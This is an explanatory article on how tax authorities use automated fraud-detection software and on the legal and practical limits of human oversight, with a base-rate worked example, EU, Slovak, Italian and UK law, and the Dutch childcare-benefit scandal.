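# Human oversight and technical audit of automated tax-fraud detection systems

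## How do tax authorities detect fraud automatically, and where do people come in?

Automated tax-fraud detection is the use of software to decide which tax returns an official should look at more closely. Tax authorities receive far more returns than their staff can read, and computers have done part of the sorting for more than half a century. The methods range from comparing a return with an employer's records to ranking millions of taxpayers with statistical models. Most produce either a risk score, which the authority uses to rank returns for likely fraud or error, or a flag, which signals that someone should look at a return. A person then takes over. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, describes this as the usual arrangement at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where the software supplies a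 score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to pursue the case.

Here, a tax examination is an official check of a taxpayer's return or books, and a technical audit is a documented check of the detection system (its data, model, controls and use) against stated criteria. People often call both "audits", which causes confusion.

The IRS's list of AI "use cases", meaning applications of AI to a particular business need, grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. It reached 225 by December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade publication summarising an inspector general's report. Only 43 of the 126 concerned tax compliance and fraud detection, by GAO's count, and 18 of those were in operation. The published list is shorter because agencies may withhold sensitive uses. FedScoop found 61 IRS entries in the Treasury's latest public inventory.

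In Britain, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) signed a ten-year, £175 million contract with the software company Quantexa in May 2026, partly to help identify tax at risk (Quantexa, 2026). *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services* (Ingham, 2026) reports a further contract worth up to £2 billion, which includes AI tools for caseworkers. The Australian Taxation Office had 43 AI models in production in May 2024, according to *Balancing innovation and integrity* (Guglyuvatyy, 2025). In June 2026 the head of Israel's tax authority, Shay Aharonovich, announced a move from scanning 4 percent of filings to scanning all of them, according to *From 4% Random Selection To 100% Audit Risk*, a law firm's article on Mondaq. Officials would still examine only the returns the software flags.

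### One return, from filing to queue

Suppose a self-employed electrician files an American income tax return that reports $90,000 of receipts, deducts $60,000 of expenses and claims a refund.

The simplest check is data matching, which compares a tax return with records from other parties. If a building firm tells the IRS that it paid an electrician $15,000 and the electrician's return omits the payment, the mismatch can raise a flag. India's tax department matches data on a large scale across income tax returns, sales tax returns, electronic invoices and the electronic bills that accompany goods in transit, according to The New Indian Express' *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance*. Matching depends on the other record having arrived. In the 2024 filing season, about 20 million US returns reported pension and similar income, and for 15 million of them the IRS did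 not yet have the payer's record when the return came in, according to *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's outside overseer. Mismatches can also have innocent causes, such as timing, classification, mistakes in the third party's data and lawful business reasons, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Tax Authority Auditing, Enforcement, and Detection* (Byrnes, 2026), a tax law professor's lecture notes.

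The next method uses hand-written rules, which are explicit tests written by officials. A rule might flag any refund above a set amount if a required document is missing. In the 2025 filing season, the IRS had 76 filters of this general kind for identity theft alone, which here means filing under someone else's name to collect a refund. The filters were based on the characteristics of known and suspected cases. If the electrician's return trips one of them, the IRS will generally hold the refund until it has established who filed. Officials can read a rule and change it quickly, but the people it targets can learn to avoid triggering it.

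A supervised model replaces the official's rule with a pattern learned from past examinations whose results the authority knows. The IRS has scored individual returns since 1969 with the Discriminant Index Function (DIF). The formula is built on data from the agency's National Research Program, which examines returns to measure compliance across whole groups of taxpayers. A higher DIF score means greater examination potential, and staff receive the returns in descending order of score. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) reports that about 29 percent of the field examinations that the small-business division closed in fiscal 2023 started this way. IRS management does not regard DIF as AI, though TIGTA points out that it is a supervised learning model. Oversight limited to "AI" could therefore miss one of the most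 consequential rankings the agency makes. Academic work with machine learning began later. *Tax Evasion Risk Management Using a Hybrid Unsupervised Outlier Detection Method* (2021) traces the first supervised application to fiscal fraud to 1999.

Anomaly detection does not need data from past examinations. A newer IRS model uses nearly every return filed for the year to learn how the lines of an individual return normally relate to one another. It then computes an expected amount for each line and compares it with what the taxpayer reported. If the expected amount for vehicle costs is $6,000, based on comparable returns, and an electrician claims $21,000, that line receives a high risk score. An examiner receives the file with the three most suspicious issues and can drop any of them or add others. The model measures how unusual an amount is, so it can also flag legitimate claims, such as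 the unusual vehicle costs of an electrician who serves remote farms.

This model also took over the work of human classifiers, who used to decide which issues on a DIF-selected return deserved attention. According to IRS management, different classifiers reached different results on the same returns. Fourteen of them have moved to conducting examinations. It is hard to tell from this alone whether the change weakened human oversight. It removed one point of human judgement, but that judgement was inconsistent, and the examiner who later reviews the return keeps full discretion.

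Network analysis examines the relations between taxpayers, not just single returns. It treats firms, directors, addresses and bank accounts as points, and invoices or shared ownership as lines between them. It can reveal, for example, that the supplier behind half of the electrician's ordinary-looking expenses has no employees and shares a bank account with five other new companies. The method matters most for value added tax (VAT), where groups of firms pass invoices round in a circle to claim refunds of tax that nobody paid. City AM's *Quantexa chief says £175m HMRC deal will 'protect taxpayers' money'* reports that HMRC hopes to use its Quantexa system to trace networks of shell companies and directors in VAT and payroll fraud.

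Authorities can combine several of these methods in one score. Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, did this for firms in a regulated part of the Greek energy market. Their model adds up evidence on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of fraud divided by the chance of no fraud):

log-odds of fraud = baseline + contribution of the firm's own figures + contribution of each network

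The parts of the score are simply added together, so an official can see whether a firm ranks high because of its accounts or its connections. Many models produce results that are harder to interpret. *TaxThemis* (2020), which proposes a visual tool for inspecting suspicious groups of firms, criticizes machine-learning suspicion scores as not explainable to tax inspectors.

People set the threshold score above which a return is flagged. Flagged returns go into a queue, and the threshold often depends on how long a queue staff can handle. *A network and machine learning approach to detect Value Added Tax fraud* (2021) reports that Bulgaria's revenue agency applied rules to every VAT return and marked 15,000 a month as high-risk. Further criteria cut these to 500, and examination found about 100 taxpayers who had taken part in fraud. For the 2021 tax year, the IRS started with 1,617 potential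 large partnerships, sent 150 to human classifiers, and had selected 82 for examination by April 2024.

Israel's tax authority has too few staff to keep up with its automated invoice checks. Businesses there request an approval number for certain invoices, and the system replies in about 0.2 seconds. It blocks around 1,000 suspicious invoices a week. In *מנהל רשות המסים* ("Head of the Tax Authority"), an article in the Israeli business daily Globes, Aharonovich says that the authority did not build up a large enough force of human controllers in advance. Ideally it would run three shifts a day with about 100 controllers in each, and with enough people it could stop another 20 to 30 percent of cases. In the United States, an IRS official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for prioritising returns because there may be nobody left to examine them.

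### Selection, investigation and decision

The steps described so far are all part of selection. Byrnes separates selection from investigation, in which an official gathers and weighs evidence, and from decision, the legal act that fixes what the taxpayer owes or sends the case to a prosecutor. The distinction is useful because the stages have very different consequences for the electrician. During an investigation, the electrician has to find receipts, answer questions and perhaps pay an accountant. The decision may change nothing, or it may lead to an assessment of more tax, a civil penalty or, in a serious case, a criminal investigation and referral for prosecution.

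Selection can itself harm taxpayers. The IRS identity-theft filters hold up a refund before any official has formed a view of the case. TIGTA found that the IRS posted returns within 13 days on average once taxpayers had proved their identity, but that figure excludes the time they took to receive the letter and respond. The boundaries between stages may also become less clear as software begins to collect records and draft the case file, because the investigator then starts from the software's account of the evidence.

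Software is especially weak at judging intent. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) defines fraud as wilful misrepresentation to obtain something of value. The electrician's return would look the same whether the electrician left out the $15,000 on purpose, which is fraud, or missed it because of a change of bookkeepers in June, which is an error. DIF, the anomaly models and most matching programmes detect returns that are probably wrong, whatever the cause. HMRC's contract with Quantexa covers both fraud and unintentional mistakes, according to Engadget's *The UK's tax authority is turning to AI to help identify fraud*. Identity-theft filters are a partial exception, because a return filed under a stolen name is hardly ever an accident.

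GAO estimates that the US federal government loses $116 billion to $304 billion a year to tax fraud, while the IRS estimates that taxpayers failed to pay $688 billion voluntarily and on time for 2021. The two estimates use different methods and differ somewhat in what they cover, but they suggest that much of what a detection system finds will not be fraud. Establishing intent requires an examination of what the taxpayer knew, what the records show, and whether the same apparent mistake recurs every year.

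### A million returns

Even a good detection system produces mostly false flags when fraud is rare. Suppose a tax authority receives 1,000,000 returns, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Its system flags 80 percent of the fraudulent returns and 5 percent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
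| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of fraudulent returns that the system flags, here 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged returns that are fraudulent, here 8,000 out of 57,500, or about 14 percent. The other 49,500 are false flags on returns with nothing wrong, so an official who opens a flagged file and knows nothing else about it should expect the taxpayer to be honest about six times out of seven.

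This happens even when the software works properly, because a 5 percent error rate, though small, applies to 990,000 people. Overall accuracy is also an unhelpful measure. A system that flagged nobody would classify 99 percent of returns correctly, compared with about 95 percent for this one.

A stricter threshold flags fewer honest returns but misses more fraudulent ones. Suppose it flags 1 percent of honest returns and 60 percent of fraudulent ones. The queue shrinks to 15,900 returns and precision rises to about 38 percent, but the system now misses 4,000 frauds instead of 2,000. Those misses can also harm honest people. When a fraudulent return in someone else's name gets through, the IRS currently takes about 18 months to resolve the victim's case.

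In 2024, the IRS identity-theft filters selected 4.4 million returns, of which 2.4 million were legitimate. Those legitimate returns made up only 1.4 percent of the 163.5 million returns filed, but more than half of the selections. TIGTA reports both figures, but a tax authority has an incentive to quote the lower one. The filters' precision, meaning the share of selected returns that were actually fraudulent, is still uncertain. By late December 2024, the IRS had confirmed identity theft in only 185,000 of that year's selections, about 4 percent, and was still evaluating others, so the precision is somewhere between 4 percent and a little under half.

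The invented example also assumes that the authority knows about the 2,000 frauds its system missed, which no real authority would. A tax authority learns the truth about a return only if someone examines it, and it mostly examines returns that already look suspicious. This is called the selective labels problem. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019) describes it in Italy, where officials choose examinations by risk and so know the corrected tax base only for a small, non-random sample of taxpayers. If the invented authority examined only flagged returns, it would find 8,000 frauds and might well conclude that it had caught them all.

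To avoid counting unexamined firms as honest, Bourazas and colleagues assume that a fraud escapes detection with some probability η. If a firm's true chance of fraud is p, its chance of appearing in the records as a confirmed fraud is (1 − η)p. When η is the same for every firm, the records understate every firm's risk by the same proportion, so the ranking of firms by risk stays the same. For example, if η is 0.4, true risks of 0.5 and 0.2 appear as 0.3 and 0.12.

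When η, the share of noncompliance that goes undetected, varies between sectors, inspection records can misrank their risks. Suppose inspectors visit restaurants constantly (η = 0.2) and consultancies hardly ever (η = 0.8). A restaurant with a true risk of 0.3 then appears to have a risk of 0.24, and a consultancy with a true risk of 0.5 appears to have a risk of 0.10. A model trained on those records will send inspectors back to the restaurants. Bourazas and colleagues report that their method also ranked firms well in simulations where detection depended on a firm's characteristics, but η itself is hard to estimate. In a demonstration where the true value was one third, the model's central estimate was 0.23. On the real data, the tax authority had already reinspected two of the six highest-ranked firms and confirmed both as noncompliant, which is encouraging, but two firms are too few to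 establish the method's precision.

The direct remedy is to examine randomly chosen returns to measure what the system misses. These examinations are expensive, and in the invented example, 10,000 of them on unflagged returns would find only about 21 frauds. An authority that judges its examiners by revenue will always be tempted to cut them. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) accordingly treats IRS selection as a problem with two goals, collecting revenue and estimating compliance in the whole population. According to the paper, earlier machine-learning work on selecting returns had left out the estimation.

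### Reviewing the case and reviewing the method

People can review individual cases or the method that selects them. In case review, an official checks one flagged return or taxpayer. In method review, people check what the system aims to find and the data, features, rules and threshold it uses to select cases. Neither can replace the other. A caseworker who looks carefully at the electrician's file can clear the electrician, but never sees the 2,000 missed frauds, and clearing false flags one at a time does not prevent the next 49,500. Someone who reviews the method will probably never hear of the electrician, but can move the threshold or remove a bad data source.

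Caseworkers and examiners review cases, and their main power is the override, a decision to depart from the system's recommendation. The information they see varies. For one IRS model that scores mid-sized corporations, human classifiers check the selected returns without seeing the scores, so a high score cannot sway them. If the taxpayer disputes the outcome, a court may also review the case.

Method review begins with the model's owners, the officials answerable for a system in use. At the IRS, the business unit that will use a model approves its start, and a February 2026 policy reinstated a separate team of tax specialists, data scientists and lawyers to check uses the agency classifies as high-impact. Internal auditors and inspectors general such as TIGTA are further removed from the model, and state audit offices such as GAO report to the legislature. Data protection authorities examine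 whether the tax authority may lawfully use the data in this way. Courts can also review the method. In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch risk-scoring system, violated the right to privacy. Byrnes describes SyRI as a welfare-fraud system, so this example comes from benefits administration.

Choices about how to select returns can easily matter more than anything that happens in case review. For the 2024 processing year, the IRS changed its identity-theft filters to stop excluding returns with a certain feature, which is redacted in TIGTA's published report. Selections of such returns rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share found legitimate rose from 22 to 50 percent. On those provisional figures, the change added roughly 71,000 returns that the IRS had not found legitimate and about 114,000 that it had found legitimate. That trade-off may have been reasonable,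 but the IRS made it for all those taxpayers at once, before caseworkers reviewed any of their returns.

People also have to choose what a model should aim for. The IRS has piloted another model that would select individual returns for examination. It would produce more assessed tax per hour of examination than the existing method, but would also raise the no-change rate, the share of examinations that end without any change to the return. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight the agency gives to revenue and how much to leaving compliant people alone. IRS management had not decided whether to use the model when TIGTA reported in May 2025.

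## What does the law require of human involvement?

The starting point in EU law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 therefore applies only if there was a decision, software alone made it, and its effects were serious enough.

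Suppose the electrician had filed with a tax authority in the EU. If software recalculated the tax and sent a €4,000 bill with no official involved, Article 22 would plainly apply. If an official asked for the receipts and read them before issuing the same bill, Article 22 would not apply. Most detection systems fall between these cases, because the software chooses the return and a person takes over afterwards.

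Article 22 does not specify how much that person has to do. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. On that reading, a decision is still solely automated if an official signs whatever the system proposes.

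### The exceptions, and the special position of tax

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises them. Tax authorities don't collect tax under contract, and consent means little when the other party can impose penalties, so in practice they need a law. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, names the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may authorise such decisions.

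That law must protect the taxpayer, but Article 22 is vague about how. For decisions based on contract or consent, it lists the rights to human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision. For decisions that a law authorises, it mentions only "suitable measures". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, removed most of the doubt in December 2023. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case, requires the same three rights in any national law that authorises automated decisions. A member state could therefore let software issue the €4,000 bill, provided the electrician can get a person to look at it. The law must also oblige the authority to use appropriate statistical methods, keep errors to a minimum and prevent discrimination, which an official cannot ensure by reading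 one file.

The court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This helps taxpayers, who rarely know that software has scored them.

Article 23, however, lets legislation restrict the rights in Articles 12 to 22 to protect important public interests, including taxation. Any restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights, be necessary and proportionate, and come with specific provisions on matters such as its scope and safeguards against abuse. A government could use Article 23 to stop a fraudster from learning which indicators raised his score. Abolishing human review of an automated tax bill would be much harder to justify, because an official can review the file while keeping the investigation secret.

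The GDPR also protects only individuals. An electrician who is a sole trader has these rights, but a limited company with the same receipts does not. Article 22 therefore does not cover a large part of VAT fraud detection.

### Is choosing someone for examination a decision?

A tax authority can argue that its software only picks returns, while officials decide what people owe. The score would then only prepare a decision, and Article 22 would not apply to it. The CJEU considered a similar argument in SCHUFA.

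A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, an agency that calculates how likely consumers are to repay. When OQ asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low.

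In tax, this would make the risk score a decision whenever officials draw strongly on it. But the judges were concerned about a gap between two organisations. The agency knew how the score worked but claimed to decide nothing, while the lender decided without knowing how it worked. A tax authority that runs its own model fills both roles, so the gap does not arise, though it could if the authority bought scores from a private data firm.

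The effects also differ. A refusal means that the applicant does not get the loan, whereas selection for examination starts an inquiry that may end with no change to the return. The main dispute is whether the burden of that inquiry is "similarly significant", and SCHUFA does not settle it. Recital 71 can be read to support either side. It states that a decision "may include a measure", which could easily cover the opening of an examination. Its examples, however, are the automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without human intervention, both weightier than a request for documents. But the recital also lists tax-evasion monitoring among the things a law may authorise, which would have little point if such monitoring could never amount to an automated decision.

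The answer probably varies by system. If a European authority ran filters like those the IRS uses against identity theft, holding a refund would look much like a decision, since the taxpayer goes without the money and no person chose to withhold it. In Bulgaria, by contrast, rules first marked VAT returns as high-risk, and further criteria then cut the list to a small fraction. The first mark alone changed little for most of these taxpayers, and the later criteria mattered far more because they determined who would be examined.

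SCHUFA also suggests a way to measure human involvement. The German court's finding concerned how often a low score led to a refusal, and a tax authority can similarly calculate the share of flagged returns that officials drop before opening an examination. If officials drop two in a thousand, it is hard to maintain that they are choosing which returns to examine. A rate of four in ten would clearly show that they have some influence, but not whether they dropped the right returns.

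### Fixed criteria and a person behind every match

The CJEU has been more specific about human review in a case on air travel. EU law requires airlines to hand over booking data, which national units compare with databases and preset criteria to pick out passengers for further checks. A Belgian association, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme. In June 2022 the court upheld it, but only by interpreting the law narrowly.

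According to the court's press release, CJEU's *The Court considers that respect for fundamental rights requires that the powers* (2022), the units may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes a further reason for this limit, which is that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match, leaving the passenger without an effective remedy in court.

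Lawyers disagree about how far this ban goes. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, calls the passage ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning to set the criteria only under very strict conditions. A second Verfassungsblog article (2023) finds the scope of the ban debatable but the demand for a meaningful human role clear. Under the wording in the press release, much depends on who approves an update. If specialists test and approve each new version of a model like the IRS's anomaly detector before it goes into use, people have reviewed the change. The court's ban would cover a model that adjusted its own weights every night after the day's examinations without human review.

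The passage on individual review may matter more for tax. The CJEU noted a "fairly substantial" number of false positives in 2018 and 2019 and concluded that the suitability of the whole scheme depends essentially on the second step, in which a person checks each match. The automated step is acceptable only because someone competent corrects it. Applying the same reasoning to the invented tax authority with a million returns would put a very heavy load on its caseworkers, because 49,500 of the 57,500 flags fell on honest people.

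The court also said that member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and that reviewers' practice must be uniform. It said they need objective criteria for judging whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in a crime and whether the automated processing is free of discrimination. Reviewers cannot detect discrimination from a single file, because it shows up only in a comparison of many matches. To let them check for it, an authority would have to give them statistics as well as files.

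None of this binds a tax authority directly. The CJEU was interpreting a directive on terrorism and serious crime, and the limit on machine learning rests partly on the directive's requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined". But at least one national court had already applied the CJEU's earlier reasoning on passenger data to taxation.

### Slovakia's cash registers

Slovak businesses send every till receipt to a central database, eKasa, in real time. The tax administration linked the receipts with other data and rated businesses for risk. *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making by the Tax Authority*, a summary on husovec.eu, describes the output as a list of risky companies that officials used to decide whom to check first. Thirty-three members of parliament challenged parts of the law behind the database.

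In November 2021, the Slovak Constitutional Court's *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2021) struck down one provision, on sending the tax administration an identifier for the buyer, but left the receipt database in place. The judges also held that the law then in force did not allow the tax administration to use the receipts for automated risk assessment, even though the software did not itself decide whom to examine. In the court's view, rating a person on the basis of blanket data collection interferes with that person's right to control information about themselves, even if the rating has no consequences. The dispute over the word "decision" therefore matters much less in Slovakia, where the scoring itself needs a legal basis.

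The authority could not supply that basis itself either. The Slovak court held that a "silent law" cannot support automated assessment, and that a manager's choice cannot replace a public debate in parliament. One of its reasons was that an automated assessment will often be an important input for an official who does not correct it critically enough, or at all. The judges offered no measurements for this and seem to have treated it as common sense.

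They then set out what a future law would have to contain. Borrowing from a CJEU opinion on passenger data, they required a person to review each positive result before the authority takes a measure that harms the individual. If opening an examination is itself such a measure, an official has to review the result before the letter goes out, because the examination comes too late to serve as the review.

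Other requirements concern the system as a whole. Officials who work with it must be able to show that they know its weaknesses and blind spots. The authority should document how much people and software each contribute at every step. Independent bodies must be able to assess the system's quality and error rate before and after it goes into use, for example by sampling decisions. Some public body or court must have the power to order corrections or, as a last resort, to stop the system. The court reasoned that individuals cannot be made responsible for correcting an administration's systematic faults through their own cases. This is a good argument for method review, and it would hold even if every case review were excellent.

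The judges acknowledged that they had no details of how the risk system worked. They did not need any because the system had no legal basis, but their requirements are a specification for legislators, not a finding about this system. The lack of a legal basis is probably common. *Error 404*, an article on the draft EU AI Act, reports that at least 18 member states frequently use AI for tax enforcement, and that most EU tax administrations use coercive systems, such as those that choose people for examination, without a specific legal basis. Bogucki (2025), in *Ethical, Legal, and Socioeconomic Aspects of Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Tax Administration*, also treats a clear statutory basis as fundamental, and mentions that Germany's tax code requires regular reviews of the AI models used in tax examinations.

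### Italy's rule and Britain's test

In Italy, an algorithm may support an administrative decision, even a discretionary one, but may not be its only basis. A human must contribute to the process and be able to check, validate or refute the result. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, set out this rule in cases about an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools, including judgment 8472 of 2019. D'Ancona (2026), the Italian contributor to a collection of national answers to one invented case, applies the rule to tax in *An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program*. In that case, a Mrs Lupin receives a tax bill and a penalty based on a data-mining system, and the authority cannot explain why.

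The last of these is the most demanding. An official who sees only a score and an "approve" button can validate the result but cannot refute it. That would require the underlying records, some idea of what the system looked at, and permission to disagree.

Italian courts also attach great weight to the authority's duty to give reasons, which may matter more to Mrs Lupin's case than whether a person took part. According to the collection's contribution on EU law, the court would annul the bill for lack of human intervention if no person took part. If a person did take part but the authority still could not explain the result, the court could annul it for lack of reasons. The contributors on the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also expect her to win because of the duty to give reasons. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, writing on Germany, say that a flag alone would not justify the bill and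 would have no value as evidence in a prosecution for tax fraud. These are lawyers' predictions about an invented case, but they agree to a notable extent.

The duty to give reasons has a weakness, though, because it applies only to the bill. Suppose the authority examined Mrs Lupin because of a flag and then found undeclared income in her bank statements. It could give good reasons for the bill without mentioning the algorithm, and nobody would learn whether the flag had been sound.

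UK law on automated decisions now differs from EU law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count.

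It also changed the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. EU law prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects, with some exceptions. British law now generally permits them, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. As safeguards, the person must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These particular safeguards do not apply if HMRC shows that an official was meaningfully involved. An authority therefore has a reason to describe slight involvement as meaningful, and courts may well have to look at what officials actually did.

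British tax law adds its own requirements, because it gives many powers specifically to an officer. Nathwani (2024) gives several examples in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*. An officer can amend a return if the officer has reason to believe that something in it is incorrect. When an enquiry ends, the closure notice must state the officer's opinion on whether the return needs amending. Nathwani warns that an officer using an opaque model can only reconstruct why the system produced its result, so the explanation is uncertain and unreliable. An officer who reads the electrician's books and forms their own view would surely satisfy the 2025 test, but it is much less clear whether an officer who starts from the score and looks for reasons to support it would do so.

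### How tax systems stay outside the AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Makers of those systems must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

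Annex III lists the areas in which systems count as high-risk, and tax enforcement is not among them. Tax enforcement systems would most plausibly qualify under point 6, on law enforcement, but Recital 59 largely rules this out by stating that systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems.

Parona reaches the same result by a different route in a contribution on EU law to the collection on Mrs Lupin's case. He relies on an exception for detecting financial fraud, which he places in point 5(d) of Annex III. In the adopted Act, that exception is in point 5(b) and qualifies the entry on credit scoring, while point 5(d) deals with emergency calls. The mistake matters because an exception for all fraud detection would be much wider than the one in recital 59, which depends on the system's administrative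 purpose. A model built for a tax authority's criminal investigators could still be high-risk. Recital 59 also isn't binding in itself and only helps courts interpret the articles and annexes.

Another possible exception to the exclusion is point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A tax authority that also pays benefits could therefore have one system that is subject to the high-risk rules and another that is not.

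The main argument for leaving tax out is that most flags lead, at worst, to more tax and a civil penalty, whereas a criminal conviction can send people to prison. A law that matches duties to risks can reasonably treat the two differently. The GDPR also still protects individual taxpayers, and in countries such as Austria and Germany a tax court investigates the facts for itself rather than accepting what the algorithm produced.

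*Error 404*, written while the Act was still a draft, argues that the line between administrative and criminal work is unworkable in tax. Because the software cannot detect intent, the same flag may lead to a corrected return or a prosecution, and officials only find out later which it will be. But most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply before anyone uses the system. Member states also define tax crimes differently, so identical tools could fall on opposite sides of the line. *European Law Restrictions on Tax Authorities' Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an editorial in EC Tax Review, also found that the GDPR and the proposed AI Act were not clear enough for taxpayers.

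The critics have the stronger argument on selection. An appeal to a tax court helps someone who has received a wrong bill, but an electrician who spends three months answering questions and then hears that the return was fine has no bill to appeal. *Error 404* relies heavily on the Dutch childcare scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly pursued thousands of families. This main example fits the critics' case less well because it concerns benefits, which point 5(a) of the adopted Act covers separately.

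Including tax in Annex III would also not have covered every detection system, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Many tax filters do only that.

The 2024 text of the Act generally applied the duties on Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the general date to December 2027 at the latest. An authority with a listed system, such as one that screens benefit claims, should therefore take its deadline from the Act as amended. The change makes little difference for a purely administrative tax model.

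### What each rule asks of the reviewer

The rules differ in whether they require a person to be present, have authority over the result, be competent, or give reasons.

| Rule | Presence | Authority | Competence | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Before a significant decision, or on request if a law allows automation | Power to change the decision, under the 2018 guidelines | Required by the 2018 guidelines | Recital 71 mentions an explanation |
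| Passenger-data judgment | A check of every match | Power to reject a match, by implication | Clear rules and objective criteria for reviewers | Grounds open to examination in court |
| Slovak ruling | Before any measure that harms the person | An outside body can order changes or stop the system | Proven knowledge of blind spots | Access to the logic is one possible remedy |
| Italian rule | A human contribution to the decision | Ability to check, validate or refute | Not specified | Full duty to give reasons |
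| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, or safeguards instead | Not specified | Not specified | Information about the decision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Oversight while the system is in use | Power to override or stop it | Competence, training and support | An explanation for some decisions |

Presence is the easiest requirement to prove, since a log can show that an official opened the file, but it is the least useful on its own. Authority and competence depend on each other, because an official needs both the power to override the system and enough understanding of it to have a basis for doing so. A duty to give reasons produces an explanation that an outsider can check.

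None of these rules sets a minimum review time per file or a maximum number of files per reviewer. A caseworker who has to clear 60 flags in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, even with full training and authority.

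## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

The two best-known failures of automated fraud detection involved benefits rather than tax, although a tax authority ran one system and the other used tax data. In the Netherlands, officials reviewed every application the software flagged, but this did little to protect the families concerned. In Australia, the government removed officials from a check they had previously made by hand.

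### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare and rent benefits. From 2013 it used a "risk classification model" to find incorrect applications. Each month, shortly before payment, staff ran the draft decisions through the model, which scored them on a set of indicators. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications, and the authority postponed payment until they had finished. The model's weights and cut-offs changed as it received new examples of correct and incorrect applications.

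According to the Dutch government's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a later analysis of the model for parliament, officials always decided on the benefit itself. They handled about 92,000 selected applications between 2014 and 2019, including 26,000 for childcare. The monthly runs stopped at the end of 2019, but the authority used the last scores for other purposes, such as choosing addresses for joint inspections, until July 2020.

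Low income was one of about 20 criteria the model used to check childcare benefit claims, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021). The tax office defended using income by citing a statistical link between income and the chance of a wrongful application. The model also used the hours of childcare claimed, the distance from home to the nursery, whether the applicant was Dutch, and the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which the authority's documentation described as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country. For rent benefit, the model checked whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably on the theory that people who enter a round figure haven't copied it from the contract.

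The government compared the people selected for review with everyone who received each benefit, using one monthly run a year from 2015 to 2019.

| | Childcare: selected | Childcare: all | Rent: selected | Rent: all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Average yearly income (applicant for childcare, household for rent) | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
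| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |

These gaps don't show how much weight any one indicator had. The indicators could strengthen or weaken one another, and their weights changed over time, so the government concluded that it could not isolate the effect of income or nationality. It partly explained the low incomes by noting that poorer families receive the largest benefits and can therefore face the largest repayments. That is a reasonable point about income, but it does not explain why the score used nationality at all.

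Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how reviewers could not see what information had produced a score. An official therefore could not tell whether a high score came from something worth asking the parent about, such as an implausible number of childcare hours, or only from a foreign passport and a low income.

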